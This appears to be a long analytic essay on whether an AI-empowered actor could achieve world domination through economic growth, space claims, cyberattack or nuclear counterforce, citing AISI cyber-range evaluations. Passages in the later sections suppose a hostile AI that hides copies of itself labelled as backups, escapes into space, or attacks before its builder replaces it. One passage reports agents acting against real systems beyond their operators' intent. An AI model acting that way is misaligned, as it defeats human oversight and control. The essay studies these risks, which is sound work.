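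Reinvested profit has a larger effect in the model, but construction takes time. Sytsma cites estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A company with a six-month lead could not turn its profits into a new chip factory before its rival caught up, unless AI made building much faster. It could instead outbid others for existing chips, since better algorithms would let it earn more from each one. Slow construction would then help it, because its rivals would have to wait years for replacements.

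An agent that controlled a bottleneck, something everyone needs and only one supplier can provide, could hold back all its rivals at once. But some of the most important bottlenecks for AI companies belong to other companies. If a leading AI company's system helped ASML design new chipmaking machines, ASML could demand a large share of the profits from them. If the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up.

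Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could buy ASML, pay its suppliers to switch sides, bribe its employees or hack its computers. Davidson thought hacking would fail because companies like ASML keep their secrets on offline machines and in people's heads. He also expected that building rival machines through ASML's suppliers would take many months. Bribery and hacking would cross boundaries in any case, so a leader that needed them would give the others grounds for stopping it.

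The others could also refuse to trade with the leader. An embargo would be as peaceful as the leader's own growth, and it should work as long as the leader has less than half the world economy and the others keep trading among themselves. But each of them could profit by breaking the embargo. If the leader has 40 percent of the world economy and countries with another 15 percent trade with it, the leader's side has 55 percent and can outgrow the rest. Waiting for clear evidence of danger is also risky. Sytsma simulated a follower that acted only after the leader's income reached five times its own. Strong restrictions on the leader's AI progress and hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12 percent of cases with it.

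### Could the leader claim space first?

Even a very large economic lead might disappear once technology reached its limits, because the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up by copying. Davidson's second argument is that the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources that nobody yet owns.

Most of these resources are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that could collect the rest might grow about a billionfold if it had enough raw materials. Suppose the leader produces 90 percent of world output when this becomes possible and claims 90 percent of the solar system. The others may later match its technology, but they would still have only a tenth of the resources.

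A leader might also claim a larger share of space than it has of the world economy. If a country with 60 percent of world output could take 90 percent of the solar system by arriving first, the race into space would create a dominant agent. The Forethought paper leaves open whether arriving first would help that much. Other countries would have a strong reason to resist if they expected the leader to use its new resources against them, though the leader might reassure them by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty.

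Whether such a claim would break a negotiated boundary depends on what the agents had agreed. A rule that protects only existing property would allow the claim. Under the Inheritance Day proposal of Peterson and colleagues, everyone would already own an equal share of space, so the leader would have to buy the resources from their owners. The agreement would have to be in place while the others were still strong enough to enforce it.

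## Does AI favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace?

An agent that doesn't want to wait for its economy to outgrow everyone else's could try to disable or take over its rivals. Computer networks are a likely place to start because an AI system can reach them without first building an army, and can attack many at once by running more copies of itself. Those networks control factories, banks, power grids, rival AI companies and possibly parts of nuclear command systems. The active shield in the Foresight Institute's plan would also depend on computers.

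But defenders can use AI as well. The same system that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the people who maintain the software.

### When both sides get better

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half its border. The wall achieves little, because an invader will go through the open half. If both sides double their spending, the invader has twice as many troops, but the wall now covers the whole border. The defender is much better off even though the ratio of spending is the same.

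Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this reasoning to zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. If a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D) / N

zero-days. Suppose there are 100 flaws. The attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender finds and fixes each beforehand with probability d. The expected number of usable flaws is then 100a(1 − d):

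| Attacker finds (a) | Defender fixes first (d) | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 99% | 50% | About 50 |

If attackers and defenders are equally skilled, better tools for finding software flaws help the attacker at first, because each side finds only a few flaws and they are rarely the same ones. Once both sides find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain that only the attacker knows. AI could therefore make software less secure for some years and more secure after that.

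In the last row, only the attacker improves, and it has about twice as many usable flaws as in the worst case of equal skill. Optimism about defence in the long run depends on defenders being about as good as attackers, which would not be true if one agent had a decisive lead in AI.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that each side's discoveries rise in proportion to its effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. For instance, if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. If two equally skilled sides find the same 50 flaws, the attacker is left with none instead of 25. But overlap barely helps the defender against a much stronger attacker. If the attacker finds 99 flaws, including all 50 that the defender fixes,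 it still has 49 left.

New flaws are a more serious problem, because programmers change software all the time. Defenders gain an advantage in the long run only if they find and fix flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

An attacker may also need only one flaw. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the expected number of usable ones is about 1, and the chance that at least one exists is 63 percent. Defenders therefore build networks in layers. If an intruder must get through three such independent layers, its chance of success falls to about 25 percent. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws and the defender fixes only 50 percent, the attacker is almost certain to find a way through every layer, so adding more layers hardly helps.

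*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the optimistic result depends on organisations investing in defence. A hospital that cannot afford to replace its old computers may keep fixing 10 percent of its flaws while attackers go from finding 10 percent to finding 90 percent. The number of usable flaws would then rise from 9 to 81 in every 100.

### Can a proof stop a more intelligent attacker?

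In the formula, a stronger attacker finds more unless d is exactly 1, in which case nothing is left to exploit. Testing cannot establish that d is 1, because a tester may always have missed something, but a mathematical proof can do so for the properties it covers. Peterson and colleagues argue on this basis that formally secure software would withstand an AI more intelligent than its makers, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

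Such an AI would therefore look for a false assumption, and several of the likely ones are about hardware. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor does exactly what its manual describes. Real processors also take time, use electricity and give off radiation, and researchers have recovered secret keys from correct programs by measuring these effects. In 2018, researchers disclosed that a common method of speeding up processors could leak data between programs, even if the programs contained no mistakes. Engineers can add such effects to their model of the processor and prove the software secure again. But the new proof covers only the effects they thought of, and a far more intelligent attacker might know of others.

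The specification may also be wrong. A bank could prove that its software makes a transfer only after someone enters the right password, and the proof would still hold if a thief emptied the account with a stolen password. Exact specifications are easiest to write for simple technical properties, such as which program may read which part of memory. Nobody knows how to write one for a rule like "these drones attack only aggressors".

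People can be easier to attack than code. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the 2026 annual report of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency. At large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began through phishing, the misuse of valid accounts, remote access services, or flaws in applications open to the public. Phishing, which means tricking people into revealing passwords or running harmful software, can succeed against code that has no flaws, and so can logging in with someone else's account.

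Most software has no such proof. The verified core of seL4, the secure operating system that Peterson and colleagues used as their main example, has roughly 10,000 lines of code, while the widely used Linux core has tens of millions. The developers of seL4 completed their first proof in 2009, but most computers still run on unverified systems. The NCSC's report describes more basic weaknesses, such as energy companies that depend on old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

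Even small repairs add up to a lot of work when they affect many organisations. In *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, Kumari describes an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in one tool used by Java applications. About 285,000 applications might need a fix, which would take 20 hours of engineering work each, or 5.7 million hours in total. Moving all of them to a secure foundation would take far longer.

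AI could reduce these costs by writing proofs as well as programs. A small checking program can confirm that a proof is valid, so the defenders could use it without trusting the AI that wrote it, even if that AI were much more capable than they are. They would still have to decide what to prove, and then replace the old software.

An attacker that could not break into a verified component might still take over the computers around it or cut off its electricity.

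### How well AI systems attack

The best public evidence on AI attackers comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model has to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of a separate set of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

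The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the estimated time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it found that this length was doubling about every 8 months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

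These doubling times are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so the tests were too easy to measure its limit. AISI also restricted how much text each model could process so that it could compare older and newer models, and the results therefore understate what the newer ones can do.

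On OpenAI's own scale for cyber risk, a model's abilities are Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model had done well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High. OpenAI sets the threshold and applies it to its own products, so tests by outsiders are useful.

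AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and asked them to gain administrative control of the research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra.

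The contrast between Sol and Astra suggests that a modest lead in AI can turn certain failure against a particular target into certain success. If this were true of targets in general, decisiveness in cyberspace would be very high, but another comparison of the two models shows a more gradual difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests of both models on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. An advantage that is overwhelming against one network may therefore be only moderate across many different ones.

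The leading companies also seem to be close to one another. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If they are right, two rival companies had similar abilities within weeks of each other. So far, the large gap is between these companies and ordinary organisations, which must defend themselves with older tools and fewer experts.

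### What the ranges don't show

AISI's ranges in April and May had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models lost no points for setting off alarms. In a company with a good security team, the first alert might lead someone to disconnect the affected machine and end the attack.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but neither people nor AI systems were responding to intrusions. It also lacked a standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A network configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying the results do not "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

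The ranges may also make attacks look harder than they are. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines, and Haigh noted that it may be more secure than many live networks. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. Larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

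Real attacks are increasing, but the numbers are hard to interpret. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Part of the rise could come from victims becoming better at recognising AI use. The attacker can also be an AI agent rather than a person or a state. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during tests, the institute's own agents and those of other organisations have acted in ways their operators did not intend, in some cases against real systems.

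An agent trying to dominate the world would have to do much more than any of these tests required. It would have to enter thousands of networks undetected, attack them at about the same time and keep control while their owners disconnected machines and restored backups. Some of those networks would belong to rivals with strong AI systems of their own. Success in a cyber range shows that a model has one of the abilities needed for such a campaign, but a range with a single target and no opponent cannot show whether the campaign would work.

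However, the attacker might not need to keep control for long. Disabling a rival's data centres for a week could be enough if the attacker used that week for a physical attack. If it stole the rival's best AI model, the rival could not undo the theft by restoring its network.

### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

Defenders already use the same models to search their own software. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial in which nine government organisations used AI to look for flaws in their public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in AI costs, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical weaknesses. They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws. Staff still had to check what the models found and put the fixes through the usual process.

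Project Glasswing, a much larger effort, has gone less well. Anthropic started the initiative of more than $100 million in April 2026 to secure the world's most critical software. Seven months later, the project had reported 37,966 findings, of which only 217 (about 0.6 percent) counted as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

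VulnCheck has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws. The count of more than 37,000 findings also includes duplicates and isn't the number of dangerous flaws waiting for repair. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, though rejecting a report takes time too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, the makers of the encryption software OpenSSL write that they received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receive as many as 70. An expert had to read each of just over 400 reports in a year, of which 43 led to a published vulnerability.

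Some organisations have responded by accepting fewer reports. The curl developers stopped offering rewards for reported flaws, and Google stopped taking new submissions to its programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026, as TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* explains. Both had received too many invalid reports, many of them written by AI. These changes may save developers time, but they could also miss real flaws as a result.

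In the formula 100a(1 − d), a flaw counts towards d only after the defender fixes it. If AI helps both sides find 90 percent of the flaws but the defender can fix only a tenth of those it finds, d is 9 percent and the attacker has about 82 usable flaws. Fixing a flaw may even help attackers for a while. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. Developers who discuss a fix in public may therefore have very little time to distribute it.

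Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but most are not used to working that fast. Kumari cites one study in which serious flaws in applications took an average of 55 days to fix. Another found that half of the flaws in software components from other suppliers were still unfixed after 358 days.

How much time defenders have depends partly on how soon attackers get similar AI. Companies such as OpenAI can monitor their customers and refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The estimate rests mainly on two models, and AISI warned that it does not predict how soon open-weight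 models will match the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

On these numbers, the delay seems too short for ordinary repairs. Suppose a new closed model reveals a set of flaws in software components, and organisations fix them at a rate that leaves half unfixed after 358 days. When an open-weight model with the same abilities appears 4 to 7 months later, between two thirds and four fifths of the flaws would remain. Organisations that repair their systems within days would have finished months earlier.

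This delay protects defenders only from attackers who must wait for the open-weight model, not from the company that built the closed one or from an AI system that has escaped its builder's control. Anthropic's early warnings to software developers through Glasswing were voluntary. A company that wanted to attack its rivals could keep its best model secret, use it to search their software for vulnerabilities and tell them nothing. In the formula, a would rise towards 1 for that company alone, while everyone else's d would stay the same.

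## Does AI favour attackers or defenders in the physical world?

Nuclear arsenals that can survive a surprise attack are the hardest existing barrier to world domination. An agent that could break into every computer network would still face missiles on submarines and in concrete silos. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave two examples of this barrier in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over anything that Russia might risk a nuclear war for. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, but they can't make it do much either.

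Goldstein and Salib conclude in a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

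### What a disarming strike needs

A disarming strike has to disable every kind of launcher within minutes. Land-based missiles take a little under half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, firing back when their sensors indicate an attack and before the first warhead lands. The attacker can shorten the warning by firing from a submarine. A missile launched this way on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026).

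Silos stay in one place, so they depend on concrete for protection. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017, better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent. If an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos and the misses are independent, about 166 silos survive at the 1985 accuracy and about 2 at the 2017 accuracy.

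Submarines and mobile launchers depend on hiding. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Russia and China keep missiles on large trucks, which can move at night or under cloud and wait in tunnels or under bridges.

An attacker that cut the links between leaders and launchers would not need to find every weapon. But the American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate automatically if it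 detected that the national leadership was gone.

Finally, missile defence has to stop whatever the victim still manages to launch. Interceptors must hit warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound among decoys that cost much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy mentions American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Between nuclear powers, missile defence helps the aggressor, because the victim's only protection is its ability to retaliate with missiles that get through. Their boundaries are therefore safer if missiles have the advantage over interceptors.

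### How certain would the attacker have to be?

Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads and each has a 95 percent chance of being destroyed before launch. About 50 survive. If the attacker's missile defence stops 90 percent of those, about five get through. Even if it stops 99 percent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one gets through.

The attacker might hope to destroy everything on the ground instead. If the strike is 99.9 percent effective and each failure is independent of the others, an average of one warhead survives, and the chance that none does is

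0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To be 99 percent sure that none survives, the attacker would need to destroy each warhead with a probability of 99.999 percent.

But failures are not independent. A submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so the 1,000 warheads might be on just five submarines. If the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine, the average number of surviving warheads is still 50. But the chance that none survives is 77 percent, compared with practically zero for 1,000 independent targets.

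A common command network is a more serious shared weakness. If every launcher needs an order sent over one network, and the attacker has a 60 percent chance of disabling it, the victim fails to retaliate at least 60 percent of the time, however many warheads survive. If there is a second, independent way to give the order, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of disabling that, the chance of disabling both is 6 percent. The British letters and the Soviet Dead Hand are backups of this kind.

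Shared weaknesses can also ruin the attack. An attacker may use the same AI system to identify every mobile launcher. If one kind of decoy fools that system, the same mistake may happen hundreds of times on the same day.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker could not be nearly certain of success, mainly because nobody can test a first strike on the real target. Even testing the malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of a war. To show with 95 percent confidence that a method fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, the attacker would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure. An AI system could run that many simulations, but what it knew of the victim's secrets would limit their accuracy.

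How much certainty an attacker needs is partly a political question. In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez says the guests think even a 95 percent effective strike would not change the stakes. Many academics agree, because the surviving 5 percent could still destroy dozens of cities. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a related argument that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. American policy has long been based on a different view, damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. An AI system with copies in many places and no concern for cities might accept far greater losses than either view assumes.

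### Are the hidden weapons becoming easier to find?

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are making concealment less effective, just as more accurate weapons have made hardening less effective. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. By 2017, the United States had drones, radar satellites and ground sensors that could send data to commanders much faster. They also note that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

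Winter-Levy accepts that the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but attributes this partly to the submarines being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. American submarines have direct access to the Atlantic and the Pacific. Snyder and Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think the American submarine force is becoming vulnerable.

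More recent work on submarines mostly favours the hiders. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found a real but gradual improvement only in AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can hide today. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, adds that the same sensors and underwater drones can protect a submarine by detecting whatever is following it.

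Mobile launchers may be more exposed, because AI is good at searching large collections of images, and states already have many pictures of these trucks. An attacker that can narrow down a launcher's location needs fewer warheads to bombard the area. But *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis, concludes that cheap or existing countermeasures can defeat the satellite radars that would track the launchers. A state can put nets over its roads or build decoy trucks even if its AI is worse than the attacker's.

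The main weakness of these studies as evidence about superintelligence is that they assess technologies people can already describe. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario, offered as an illustration rather than a prediction, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress, and the United States would not yet have deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines. Sensing technology would already be 50 years ahead of the level otherwise expected when those submarines retire.

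### Could superintelligence change the result?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects AI to make it possible to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. As a small example of what superior defences can do, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped "99%". That is an excellent result against conventional missiles, but if the three that got through had been nuclear, they might have destroyed three cities.

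Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sets out two opposing views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think superintelligence could create temporary opportunities for a disarming strike. RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. Geist's argument is strongest if both sides have good AI, because a side with much weaker AI might produce decoys that its rival immediately recognises as fake.

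Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio to explain how a lead in AI could matter without any exotic weapon. The ratio compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, defending costs more than attacking. If AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the cost advantage shifts to the defender.

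Pimpale's figures do not quite support this reversal. He predicts that AI could reduce military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, but his example needs a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the interceptor's cost down to the missile's, and the victim could still add cheap decoys.

Even a tenfold cost reduction may be hard to reach. Pimpale looked at the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. The rest of the reduction would have to come from manufacturing and materials. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there too. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Design and testing account for most of the price, and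 AI could do much of both.

The victim also has time to respond if it sees the danger coming. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors, but Winter-Levy points out that they might not notice that an AI system had become much better at interpreting data their enemy already collected. The quickest route to a disarming strike may therefore also be the hardest to see. Still, he expects governments to take much longer to test and trust a new capability than AI takes to produce it. An AI agent acting for itself would not have to wait for a government to do this, but it would first need control of the weapons.

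### Drones, robots and pathogens

In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia on lorries and used them to attack bombers on their airfields. The operation let cheap drones reach expensive targets that distance had protected. It also suggests that even perfect missile interceptors would not make an aggressor safe, since a state could in principle smuggle a nuclear device into an aggressor's territory before a war instead of launching it during one.

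The attack did not come close to disarming Russia, which still had its submarines, silos and mobile launchers. Bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of an arsenal to hit. Lorries had to carry the drones near their targets because small machines cannot carry enough energy to fly far. A swarm of mouse-sized drones would have the same problem. Somebody would have to bring it close to hundreds of guarded sites, and a single discovery could give away the plan.

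Mass production does not clearly favour attack or defence, because a factory that makes attack drones can also make drones that shoot them down. If both sides have similar technology, the side with more factories gains the advantage. An agent that gained a lead in production through trade and investment could turn it into a military lead within weeks, if its robot factories could switch products that quickly.

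Robots might matter most after a victory. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had overwhelming technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars because it could not impose its political preferences. Part of the problem was that controlling a hostile population for many years took many soldiers and a lot of money. An agent with millions of obedient robots to patrol streets and run power stations could stay as long as it liked, which would bring it closer to domination than better weapons alone.

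Engineered pathogens probably favour the attacker at present. An attacker needs only one successful release, while defenders must protect billions of people, and a disease can spread before anyone identifies it. AI could also help defenders by detecting outbreaks sooner and speeding up the design and production of vaccines. The balance depends largely on whether defenders can respond faster than the disease spreads.

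A pathogen is also a poor means of control. A state that releases one endangers its own people. An AI system cannot be infected, but as long as it relies on people to run power stations and chip factories, releasing a pathogen would kill workers it needs. This deterrent would disappear once robots could do the work.

### Could a defensive AI stop a hostile one?

If one AI system tried to take over, others might be strong enough to stop it. If these others reliably do what their operators intend, they could look for software flaws, watch for new diseases and guard physical infrastructure. They could also monitor other AI systems and help officials decide what to do in a crisis.

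The defenders' chances depend on how the attack begins. A hostile system might spend years making itself useful and gaining access to companies and governments before it acted. It might also strike during or soon after its development, even with poor odds, if it expected its builder to replace it within months. Defenders have more time in the slow case, but the attacker may already be running some of their systems. An early attack would probably come from a weaker opponent.

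Layered defences, like those that protect computer networks, could help here too. For example, a logistics AI might pass its safety tests, then hide copies of itself on its customers' computers and label them as backups. The tests would have failed to catch the problem, but a network monitor might still detect the unusual traffic, and staff could disconnect the machines.

Legal limits give attackers an advantage because only defenders obey them. A hostile AI can run itself on hacked servers and use stolen money to hire people. A defensive AI whose operators obey the law cannot enter those servers without the owners' permission, even to remove the hostile AI. In many countries, only the police or another public body could authorise entry without that permission, and the hostile AI could move its copies to a country where that authority did not apply.

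Obeying the law has some advantages for a defensive AI. Governments and companies can openly give it money, computing power and information, and the public has more reason to trust its warnings. A state could also pass laws that let its defensive systems act faster. But a system allowed to enter any computer and disable any rival would itself be well placed to take over, so its operators would need very strong evidence that they could control it.

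An agent is harder to defend against if it grows strong without breaking any law. Others may have no grounds to stop it until it breaks one, and by then it may be too strong to stop. Its human owners may even want it to seize power, and an agent that follows their wishes perfectly would then try to do so. Negotiated boundaries would therefore have to restrict some dangerous preparations as well as attacks.

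### Resources nobody has claimed

A defence strong enough today may fail if an attacker can use resources the defender has left unused. Companies and governments might direct their AI systems to protect people on Earth without authorising them to settle space. A hostile system that escaped into space could then build there without competition. In time, it might make a weapon that no force on Earth could stop, or divert an asteroid towards the planet.

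This suggests that a defender must, at minimum, already command enough resources to defeat anything others could build from resources unclaimed by the defender. An Earthbound defender would fall far short of this against an opponent that could eventually collect most of the sun's energy. Similarly, if a weapon that nobody has invented yet would be decisive, the defender must understand it well enough to protect against it before an attacker develops it.

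In practice, a defender might not need to own the solar system to protect itself, provided it could detect weapons construction early and reach the site in time. An attacker would need years to turn raw materials in space into weapons, unless its robots multiplied very quickly, and its structures would be fragile during that time. For example, one cheap projectile from Earth might break apart a very large, thin mirror for focusing sunlight.

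It would still need the right to inspect and, if necessary, attack such projects. An agreement that gave everyone a share of space but did not fund monitoring would not remove the danger. Giving one defender enough resources to meet the standard alone would create another danger, because that defender could probably overpower everyone else. A group of agents could meet the standard jointly, with each controlling only part of the force.

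Distance might eventually make defence easier. A missile fired from Earth at a base on Mars would take months to arrive, which gives a target that can move plenty of time to do so. A laser beam is much faster, but its operator still sees the target with a delay. If a spacecraft is 10 light-minutes away, the operator's image of it is 10 minutes old, and the beam needs another 10 minutes to arrive. In those 20 minutes, a spacecraft accelerating at only a tenth of Earth's gravity could end up about 700 kilometres from where the operator expected it.

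The defender's advantage may not grow steadily with distance. Everything in Earth orbit is close together, and debris endangers everyone. Agents spread across the solar system would be safer, but better engines could later make them easy to reach again. Physics strongly favours the defender only on the largest scales, where the expansion of the universe carries galaxies apart. Distance does not help a city, which cannot move out of the way, so it would protect scattered agents much sooner than it would protect people on Earth.

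### When could one field decide everything?

A defender may be secure against missiles and still lose to a pathogen. If any one of five independent kinds of attack could destroy it, and it has a 90 percent chance of withstanding each, its chance of surviving all five is only 59 percent. Adding more layers of defence where it is already secure does little to raise that chance.

But a defeat in one field is fatal only if the attacker wins before its rivals can respond with weapons from another. Disabling a rival's computers, for example, is not enough if the rival can still retaliate with submarines. The attacker must also be able to keep itself running afterwards and, if it wants to rule, to control whoever is left.

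Progress in the five fields is unlikely to be independent if AI does the research in all of them. An agent with far better AI might find submarines, break into command networks and design cheap interceptors at about the same time. It could then combine partial successes, for instance by delaying an order to retaliate for an hour while its drones looked for the remaining launchers. It might therefore overpower its rivals without a decisive lead in any single field.

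## Would many AI agents check one another or combine?

A balance of power can also fail if several agents act as one, even if none of them outgrows the rest. Ten AI systems that each have 6 percent of the world's strength would together hold a majority.

People who favour a world of many AI systems expect them to restrain one another. Foresight Institute quotes Drexler, who argued in the 1980s that because institutions can control other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems". It also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who thought it likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He compared this to human society, where most people are good and together contain the few who aren't.

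Drexler's claim is about what is possible, while Altman's is about what is likely. Altman's claim holds only if most of the systems behave well at any given time, and if systems that can unite against a rule-breaker do not unite against everyone else. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether private police companies would meet the second condition.

### What happens when protectors compete

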